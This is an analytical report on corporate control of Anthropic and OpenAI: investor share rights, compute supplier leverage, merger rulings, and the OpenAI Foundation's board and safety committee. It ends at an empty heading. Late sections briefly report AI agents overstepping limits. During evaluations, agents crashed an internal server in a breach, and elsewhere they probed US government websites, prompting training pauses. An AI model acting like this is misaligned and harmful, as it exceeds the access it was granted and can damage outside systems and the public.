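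Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares, with one vote each, when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore cannot gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, and if it sells them, the buyers get the votes. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) notes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. This is because the founders' share has 50.1% of the votes, so even a single buyer of Amazon's whole stake could not outvote them.

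### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's business after the October 2025 restructuring, and the OpenAI Foundation owned about 26%. Other investors and employees held the remaining 47% or so. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gave the same figures for the two largest holders the following August.

The foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's whole board comes from a special share called Class N. The foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board through that share, according to Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries a claim on profits and almost no votes.

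Microsoft's other rights are harder to establish. The terms the companies announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft a license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. They also required an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's board had previously decided. The panel's verdict affected some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, but the panel did not judge whether a model was safe to release. The announcement mentioned no Microsoft veto over releases, new shares or a sale. But it was only a summary, and investors with a 27% stake very commonly negotiate some protection against dilution or an unwanted sale.

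### How the three bodies of law treat these rights

The table is based on each investor's shares and known board rights, not its supply contracts. Since CFIUS reviews only foreign investors, the last column describes a hypothetical foreign holder in the same position.

| Position | Delaware's 2025 definition | Merger law | CFIUS, if the holder were foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preferred stockholders before the listing: one director of seven | No control | No control under the US filing rule; unlikely in the EU; material influence possible in the UK | Probably no control, but the right to nominate a director allows a review |
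| Amazon or Google: a large stake with no ordinary votes | No control | No control under the US filing rule; unlikely in the EU; uncertain in the UK | Probably no control, and no review without access or involvement |
| Microsoft: about 27%, with no power to appoint directors | No control | No control under the US filing rule; unlikely in the EU without further vetoes; material influence in the UK | Uncertain, because it depends on contractual rights |

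Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder includes a one-third minimum, measured by votes in the election of directors rather than by equity. The foundation alone elects OpenAI's board, so Microsoft's stake of close to one-third does not meet that minimum, and neither would a stake of 40%.

The outcomes of UK merger reviews depend on more than shareholdings. In March 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control its policy. In November 2024, the CMA decided that Google lacked even material influence over Anthropic, though Google has invested far more since then.

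German law could treat non-voting stock differently because its 25% threshold applies to capital as well as votes. A purchase that raised an investor's stake to 27%, the size of Microsoft's, could therefore count as a concentration even if none of the shares carried votes. Amazon's 23.6% would fall just below the threshold, but the authority could still examine whether Amazon had competitively significant influence.

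None of the known board or share rights would let Amazon, Google or Microsoft veto a safety decision. The preferred director at Anthropic came closest, but only as one vote on a divided board.

### Could unpublished agreements contain more?

A charter is an incomplete guide to investors' power because investors often put their vetoes in separate contracts. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* drew on the company's charter, obtained from the State of Delaware, but still concluded that "most questions remain" about the trust. Shortly before Anthropic published its listing documents, loops wrote that the Investors' Rights Agreement probably gave the preferred director some powers that the certificate did not mention.

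That suspicion was reasonable, and outsiders can now check it against published documents. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October included 33 exhibits. The exhibits include the investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, the trust and founder agreements, and five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom.

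Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out much of the commercial contracts. The redactions cover how much revenue the company must earn to unlock Google's money, how much computing capacity unlocks Amazon's, and some of the prices at which debt converts into shares. The rule Anthropic cited allows a company to omit terms only if they are not material and the company treats them as private or confidential. A veto over model releases would be very hard to call immaterial, so the redactions probably do not hide one. The hidden revenue targets are more of a concern, because outsiders cannot tell whether delaying a release by three months would make Anthropic miss a target and lose access to money.

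The disclosures are less informative about the past, because an agreement filed in October 2026 may differ from the one in force when the 61% rule applied. It may not show which decisions the preferred director could have delayed then.

The suspicion about unpublished terms is harder to dismiss at OpenAI. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI as saying in June 2026 that it had "recently submitted a confidential S-1", the registration statement a company files before listing its shares, and that a listing might be some time away. A confidential filing goes to the regulator before investors can read it. The public version must include OpenAI's material contracts, which would be much better evidence of Microsoft's approval rights than a press announcement.

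## Do the companies that supply computing power control AI developers?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft get little power over OpenAI and Anthropic from their shares. But they also rent out the computers that train and run the models, and neither developer could operate for long without rented machines. A supplier that could credibly threaten to withdraw those machines would have some power over the developer's decisions, regardless of its voting rights.

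### How a compute partnership works

The most detailed official account is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff used the agency's power to demand confidential documents, which covered the period up to September 2024. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

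In these partnerships, the cloud company invests in the developer, and the developer commits to spending a large part of the investment on the cloud company's services. Anthropic committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon's first investment. It committed to spending at least $3 billion with Google, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested.

This lowers the investor's risk. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, the developer spends $4 billion of that on the cloud company's machines, and providing them costs the cloud company $2.4 billion. The cloud company has earned back $1.6 billion even if its shares in the developer turn out to be worthless. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could also resell the machines or use them itself if the developer ran out of money.

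FTC staff found several other kinds of rights, though no single partnership necessarily had them all:

- Exclusivity. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. A looser version is a right of first refusal, under which the developer must offer the supplier each new order before going elsewhere.
- Parity. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.
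- Revenue share. The cloud company receives part of what the developer earns, so a delayed release also delays some of its income.
- Consultation. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
- Access. Cloud companies could use some of the developers' models and research. One saw its partner's revenue trends every week.

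Of these, the parity term comes closest to a direct say over releases. But it can only delay a model until the partner's cloud is ready, and the partner cannot use it to force a release. Consultation and access matter more for safety delays, because a supplier that learns of a delay early can object while the developer is still deciding.

A newer kind of arrangement finances the equipment itself. In Anthropic's case it works like this:

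1. A company created for the purpose borrows money from investors.
2. It buys TPUs, which are Google's own AI chips.
3. It leases the chips to Anthropic, whose rent repays the investors.
4. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, supports the safest part of the debt in case the chips lose more value than expected.

*Anthropic's S-1*, from Augment, describes one such deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Forkast puts Anthropic's debt of this kind at $71 billion. The lenders have no votes at Anthropic, but the company owes the rent whether or not its next model is ready.

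### What the merger authorities decided

Competition authorities in Britain, Germany and the EU have examined five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. They asked about the technology companies' influence over the developers' commercial policy but did not examine their influence over safety.

| Partnership | Authority and date | Did it find influence? |
|---|---|---|
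| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany, November 2023 | Yes, but it had no jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Mistral | UK, May 2024 | No |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | It found no lasting control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK, September 2024 | It found a merger, but no harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | It left the point open |
| Google and Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | No |
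| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK, March 2025 | Yes, but not control of policy |

Germany's Federal Cartel Office believed that Microsoft had gained competitively significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI did too little business in Germany at that time for the office to review the deal. Fortune (2024) reported that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

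The UK's CMA went furthest in explaining when dependence on a supplier gives that supplier influence. According to its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a compute contract can confer material influence if the developer depends on the supplier so heavily that the supplier can affect the developer's commercial policy. Signs of this include exclusivity that locks the developer in and terms that limit how it sells its technology. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* adds that the supplier need not own any shares in the developer.

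Mistral, a French developer, was far from that point. It bought a fairly modest share of its computing power from Microsoft and was free to use other clouds. Microsoft had invested €15 million, which would have become a stake of less than 1%. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised the test as vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in a developer. Companies may well find the test's results hard to predict, but the CMA found material influence in only one of the four partnerships where the developer stayed in business as a separate company.

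Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team in March 2024, including two co-founders, and the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* treated the hiring and the related agreements as a merger. A large technology company can therefore take over most of what matters in a developer without first gaining influence over its board. Microsoft had made a similar offer to OpenAI's staff during the crisis of November 2023.

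The CMA's two Anthropic decisions differed, although Amazon and Google held similar rights, including the right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Amazon notes that Amazon also had a right to hear first about a possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. According to Competition Intelligence (2024), the CMA thought consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon's rights did, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and Amazon and Anthropic's combined share of supply was too small. Anthropic's revenue has since grown so much that turnover would almost certainly not prevent a new review.

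The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, partly because other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and might want different things. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on one company, and its agreements with Google did not require it to get Google's consent for any course of action. In internal documents, the CMA found plenty of contact between the companies, most of it technical.

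### Why the UK found that Microsoft influenced OpenAI

OpenAI was much more dependent on Microsoft. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft accepted. The CMA was too late to review that initial gain in influence, so it asked whether Microsoft had since gained control of OpenAI's policy.

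It concluded that supplying OpenAI's computing power gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". This leverage had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. But Microsoft couldn't determine what OpenAI did. OpenAI had still found new investors, done business with Microsoft's competitors and gone against Microsoft's interests on compute.

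In January 2025, while the investigation was still open, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. It kept a right of first refusal over most new capacity but allowed OpenAI to build more with others, mainly for research and training. The CMA relied particularly on these changes when it found no control, and might have decided differently if the old terms had still applied.

OpenAI changed its account during the case. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of their use. By then OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over its restructuring, so it had a reason to emphasize the pressure. The CMA's reading of both companies' internal documents is better evidence,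 and it supports the later account on commercial matters. The published decision doesn't describe Microsoft using compute to change a safety decision, but the CMA removed many passages for confidentiality, including most of the detail about how the pressure worked.

### The contracts as they stand

OpenAI now has more freedom to choose its cloud providers. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A further revision in April 2026 made Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI was to keep sharing revenue with it until 2030, up to a cap.

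Microsoft and OpenAI's public summaries don't make clear whether the license would let Microsoft release a finished model that OpenAI had held back on safety grounds. This question has little to do with computing power.

OpenAI's other suppliers include CoreWeave, Google, Cerebras and Oracle, whose contract is reportedly worth about $300 billion over five years. OpenAI also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, and the two companies agreed in February 2026 to expand it by $100 billion. Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, part of it subject to conditions, so the circular pattern that FTC staff described has continued with a new partner.

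Anthropic buys computing power from even more companies, and most of them are also its investors. The table combines figures from InterCapital, AllMind and Zinner. The SpaceX price comes from Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to buy | Investment or financing for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years | $5 billion in April 2026, and up to $20 billion more on milestones |
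| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, from 2027 | About $10 billion from Google and $1 billion from Broadcom for shares in November 2026, with further financing available from both |
| Microsoft | $30 billion of cloud services | Up to $5 billion |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | None known |
| AMD | Chips, delivered in stages | Up to $5 billion, half of it already paid |

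These announced deals are a small part of the total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. Zinner reports that by the final prospectus in November, the company's total commitments came to about $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

Broadcom's position is the most unusual because it supplies equipment, supports the lease debt, owns non-voting shares and offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay the rent. Rijo's article on the listing exhibits puts the loan facility at $42 billion at 9% interest, so borrowing all of it would cost Anthropic about $3.8 billion a year in interest. Under UK merger guidance, a lender may have influence over a company if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company follows a particular policy. Whether Broadcom could do this depends on the conditions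 in the loan agreement. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Could a supplier cut off a developer that delays a model?

A supplier usually can't lawfully cut off a developer in the middle of a fixed-term contract unless the developer fails to pay or breaks another important term. A developer that delays a model but keeps paying would ordinarily have done neither. If the supplier stopped anyway, it would owe damages, and a court might order it to keep supplying.

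Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is an exception. According to Your AI Reference, either side can end it on 90 days' notice. If that right is unconditional, SpaceX could lawfully use it in response to a safety delay, or for no reason. But SpaceX has little motive to end the contract over a safety delay, because it owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic and would benefit from the delay. The right to end the contract would be more useful for pressing Anthropic on something else.

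Suppliers can also apply pressure without ending a contract. They can refuse to sell more capacity, give other customers the newest chips first, or stay out of the next funding round. These steps need not breach the contract, and they could hurt a developer whose computing needs are growing as fast as OpenAI's did during its years with Microsoft. They are a more realistic threat than a sudden cutoff and would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

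How much the threat matters depends on how easily the developer could move. The FTC report describes contractual obstacles, such as exclusivity and minimum spending, and technical ones, since software tuned for one supplier's machines may need reworking for another's. Some cloud companies also charge customers to move their data out. The biggest obstacle may be finding enough spare machines. Anthropic (2026) signed its expanded agreement with Google and Broadcom in April and expected the capacity to start arriving in 2027, at least eight months later. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to find replacement capacity.

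A developer with a single supplier of computing power would have to stop altogether if that supplier left. Having several suppliers makes it less dependent on any one of them. Suppose a developer rents equal amounts from four companies and uses 90% of the total. If one company leaves, the developer still has 75% of the original total and must cut its computing work by a sixth. It could probably do that by postponing some research, without turning customers away.

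A count of suppliers can overstate a developer's independence. Anthropic lists Google and Broadcom separately, but both are involved in the same chips, and a dispute with Broadcom could affect the equipment, the lease debt and the loan at once. Suppliers may also all be short of capacity at the same time. FTC staff found that the large cloud companies were struggling to meet demand in 2023 and 2024.

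Large suppliers can also lose money by cutting off a developer. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would damage one of its biggest customers and reduce the value of its own shares in the company. This protects developers less when computing power is scarce, because a cloud company that can quickly rent the same machines to someone else loses less by withdrawing them.

The claim that dependence amounts to control is too strong for either developer today. Delaware's courts rejected it for a company that could barely function without its manager, and the US merger filing rule does not take supply contracts into account. The claim is strongest for OpenAI before January 2025, when it had one main supplier that was also its largest investor. The CMA did not rule on whether those earlier terms amounted to control, because it judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025. Both developers have since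 spread their purchases across more suppliers.

### Payments that a delayed model must still cover

None of the known contracts gives a supplier a veto over safety delays. But the developer still owes fixed monthly payments during a delay, which makes delaying more expensive even if no supplier objects.

This pressure doesn't come from what any one supplier wants. In some ways a supplier with a fixed contract has less reason to care about release dates, because it gets paid anyway. Its interest in an early release comes from its stake in the developer and any share it receives of the developer's revenue. If delaying a model cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales and Microsoft were due 20%, the figure often reported, Microsoft would lose $400 million, or receive it later if total payments still reached the cap.

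Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic therefore needs rapid growth, outside money or its savings to cover these commitments and its other costs.

But Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the listing raised about $117 billion more after expenses. Together, these would cover roughly three and a half years of commitments at the first year's rate. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months, customers would still be paying for its existing models. If the delay reduced that quarter's revenue by 15%, Anthropic would lose about $2.5 billion, or 1% of its cash.

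Anthropic can therefore afford a delay of a few months, and its pause of new advanced releases on 30 November, days after its listing closed, is consistent with that. A halt lasting years would be harder to afford. Even if Anthropic spent all $248 billion on its commitments, it would still owe some $650 billion, which would have to come from future revenue or new investors. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as leaving any broader slowdown in development to the industry as a whole, and commitments on this scale are one reason a company might not want to slow down alone.

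Some financing also depends on progress. Amazon's further $20 billion depends on Anthropic reaching milestones, and AMD's remaining money depends on the delivery and use of its chips. A delay that slowed growth could prevent Anthropic from receiving some of this money. The listing reduced that risk by turning $12.5 billion of conditional financing from Google and AMD into cash.

OpenAI has had less financial slack. In November 2025, Sam Altman said its commitments were about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected annualized revenue to be just over $20 billion by the end of 2025. A few months later, OpenAI reportedly told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, which suggests that some of the larger figure was flexible. OpenAI still paused some of its training in August 2026, so large commitments don't rule out a short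 pause.

If OpenAI or Anthropic shortened a safety test only because payments for computing power were due, no supplier would have overridden the company, since nobody would have used or threatened to use a power over the decision. But a developer that could no longer pay during a long halt would have to ask its suppliers and lenders for more time, and any of them could agree only on the condition of an earlier release.

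## Does OpenAI's nonprofit parent control the company?

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company by every legal test. It chooses the whole board of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models, and a foundation committee can halt a release. It is much harder to tell whether the foundation supervises the company in practice, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board and OpenAI publishes very little about the committee's work.

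### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, a limited partnership, to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, which ran the partnership, so the nonprofit's board governed the business no matter how much investors put in as limited partners. When the partnership later became a limited liability company, the nonprofit kept control through the same kind of managing entity.

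Investors also agreed to a limit on their returns, which for the first round was 100 times the amount invested. An investor that put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If its stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said later investors would have lower caps, but it never published the full terms.

The cap on returns ordinarily did little to reduce the pressure for revenue. An investor that had reached its cap would gain nothing more from an early release, but few investments return 100 times their cost. The rules on conflicts of interest probably mattered more. OpenAI said in 2019 that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and that those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

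The mission also had legal priority over profit under the subsidiary's operating agreement, as Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocacy groups and former OpenAI staff, pointed out in May 2025. A public benefit corporation's directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless its charter created one. Nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) had stressed that even the old structure needed continuing oversight from the nonprofit's board.

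### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the company. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would work on charitable projects in health care, education and science and have no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already reviewing OpenAI's plans. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the revised deal on 28 October.

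The deal removed the caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every shareholder now has ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. The foundation received 26% of the equity, then worth about $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's share. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the stake dropped to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion. The dilution does not affect the foundation's power to appoint directors.

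Commentators disagree about whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Its ordinary stake in the old company was reportedly only about 2%, but it was also entitled to all profits above the caps. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put its loss at more than $250 billion and possibly more than $500 billion. Any such figure depends heavily on the caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed, and on how likely its profits were to exceed them. The foundation's defenders can reply that it now has wealth it can spend, whereas its old claim might never have paid anything. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, made roughly this argument as chair of OpenAI's board, saying that the nonprofit gets a direct path to major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives.

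The new arrangement also gives the foundation a reason to want a higher share price. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the warrant could bias the foundation toward speed when it decides whether to release a model. The foundation's ordinary stake seems more worrying, because a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $1.9 billion on paper. A three-month delay would make little difference to the warrant, whose target is 15 years away.

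### What California and Delaware secured

State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave them power over OpenAI's recapitalization because it involved a charity's assets. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California and Delaware agreed not to object to the deal in return for largely overlapping commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fuller text, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes Delaware's conditions.

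Under the most unusual commitment, the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or anything else. If three months of testing would mean $2 billion in lost revenue, OpenAI's board could not lawfully give that loss any weight, although the board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could.

This duty is in the company's charter, so it binds the directors more firmly than a policy would, but the published terms do not define "safety and security issues". A decision to release a dangerous model surely counts, but it is less clear whether cutting the safety budget or lobbying against a safety law would. Nobody seems to have tested in court how the duty fits with the Delaware statute that requires the same directors to balance several interests.

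The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the foundation. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. California also required the company and the foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Its Preparedness Framework, which predates the deal, gives the committee the smaller role of reviewing the chief executive's decisions.

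The remaining terms concern people, information and notice:

- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can observe all its board and committee meetings and must receive whatever its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least one more foundation director had to serve only on the foundation's board.
- The company must give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.
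- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in its own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

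The memorandum requires the foundation to notify California's attorney general before giving up its special shares, but it doesn't let the attorney general veto the plan. The attorney general would have three weeks to study it and could go to court. The foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, with no minimum period. These terms protect the foundation from the company's managers and investors much better than they protect the mission from the foundation's own board.

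### Can other stockholders remove directors or change the terms?

Stockholders other than the foundation can remove the company's directors but can't choose any. Both states' documents give the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but don't use that word for its power to remove them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described both powers as exclusive. The company's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain cites, lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

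Suppose every share carries one vote on removal and the foundation opposes it. If the foundation holds 26% of the shares, the other stockholders have 74% of the votes. Removal requires 66.7%, so about 90% of their votes would have to favor it. If the foundation holds 22.3%, about 86% would. In either case, the removal would fail without Microsoft's support, because the remaining stockholders have less than two-thirds of the votes.

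On a board of nine, investors could remove three directors in a year, but they couldn't take over the board this way because the foundation would pick the replacements. They might still influence it, since a director may hesitate to vote for a long halt if they expect to be removed for it. The threat is weak today but would grow if the foundation's stake shrank. With a 15% stake, the foundation would lose a removal vote if about 78% of the other votes went against it.

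Investors have less chance of rewriting the terms, because the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more of the foundation's special stock or amend the charter in ways that specifically harm the foundation's rights. It also needs approval to create new shares that vote on directors, except for certain uses of Class B, an existing class of shares.

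### How the three bodies of law treat the foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a controlling stockholder under Delaware's 2025 definition because it can elect a majority of the board, even though other stockholders can remove directors. It therefore owes those stockholders a controller's duty of loyalty. A halt ordered for safety reasons would be hard to challenge as a breach of that duty, because the foundation's shares would lose value along with everyone else's.

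The foundation also controls the company under merger law. Its power to appoint the whole board meets the US merger filing rule and gives it sole control in the EU. In the UK, that power is enough for material influence and probably for a higher level of control. The UK finding that Microsoft had material influence is compatible with this, because more than one holder can have material influence.

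CFIUS has no reason to review the foundation's position because the foundation is American, but a foreign holder of the same stock would have control under CFIUS's rules.

These tests show that the foundation controls the company, but not who controls the foundation. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and the directors of OpenAI's foundation choose their fellow directors and successors.

### The same people on both boards

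In October 2026, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September. When the foundation's board considers whether to remove the company's directors, most of its members are therefore voting on their own seats.

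If the nine directors who sit on both boards have already approved a release as directors of the company, the foundation's board is unlikely to review it independently. The agreements require these directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, but training does not make the second review independent. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". That is a reasonable aim, because two boards with different members could give managers conflicting instructions. Directors who know the business can also supervise it better.

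The overlap also affects the power to dismiss the chief executive. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk, told a court in 2026 that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Before the restructuring, it required only a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, which used that power in November 2023. If the company has eight non-employee directors, six must now agree, so three can block the dismissal. The foundation could replace those three, but if its board acts by simple majority, that would take six of eleven votes, at least four of them from people who also sit on the company's board.

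According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten foundation directors serving before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 lead banks that are OpenAI customers. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's board decide who qualifies. A customer relationship is weak evidence that a director would approve a dangerous model, but it does make the board less independent than the word "independent" suggests.

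Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that the foundation wants stronger oversight. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% risk within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company looking for a compliant director would be unlikely to choose someone who publishes such views. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as a public relations move that met the one-year deadline with about six weeks to spare. Both explanations could be true, and his vote counts the same regardless of why he was appointed.

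Christiano also joined the SSC, where an extra vote matters more than on a board of eleven. In September 2024 the committee consisted of Kolter and three other directors, and those three now sit on the company's board. If nobody else has joined or left the committee, they make up three of its five members. This is allowed because only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board.

### What the safety committee has done

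The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen making a common criticism, that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two formal delays are some evidence that it has, and the dismissal of the chief executive in 2023 was a failed attempt to do so. However, the reported testimony does not include which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's description would fit either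 a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month halt over a serious danger. There is no public record of the committee permanently stopping a model.

It is also unclear how much the committee can check for itself. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. As of September 2026, the foundation had hired staff for grantmaking but had no chief executive of its own, and Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help with oversight. Taylor testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark doesn't prove that he thinks the foundation has no oversight role, but one would expect the chair of a supervising body to describe it differently.

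The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was the hardest test so far. In late June, OpenAI's incident responders had linked suspicious activity to one of its model evaluations but said there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI later said that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would oversee its investigation of the breach. Whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings is not public. If it didn't, it could hardly have used its right to halt a model in response to them.

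Not For Private Gain lists the duty to consider only the mission as "potentially noncompliant", partly because of this breach. That assessment goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The breach shows that OpenAI handled a serious risk badly, but a board can do that without weighing stockholders' profits. Minutes showing what the directors considered would be much better evidence, but they are private.

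The committee also depends on employees willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee and two advisory bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI maintained that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The committee does not appear to have replied publicly.

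### Who ordered the 2026 training pauses?

Public accounts attribute the training pauses in August and September to OpenAI as a company and don't identify the person or body that ordered them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company moved resources to safety during the August pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted the company as promising to resume after the September pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The decision to pause again came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites.

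Management probably ordered both. OpenAI's own framework assigns such operational decisions to the chief executive or a designee, and if the SSC had forced a halt, OpenAI would have had good reason to mention it to critics who doubted the committee's independence. The committee may still have been consulted, or have asked for the pause privately. Both states are most specific about the committee's power to halt a release. It could halt training only if that counts as one of the other "mitigation measures" it can require, which seems a natural reading but is not explicit.

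Staff can also stop individual runs. Fortune (2026) described monitoring tools that alert internal safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The teams must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It makes sense for employees to have this power, because a committee of part-time directors could not act that quickly. The committee is better suited to deciding whether the company should start again, but it is not known whether it had any say in that after either pause.

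### OpenAI's answers to its critics

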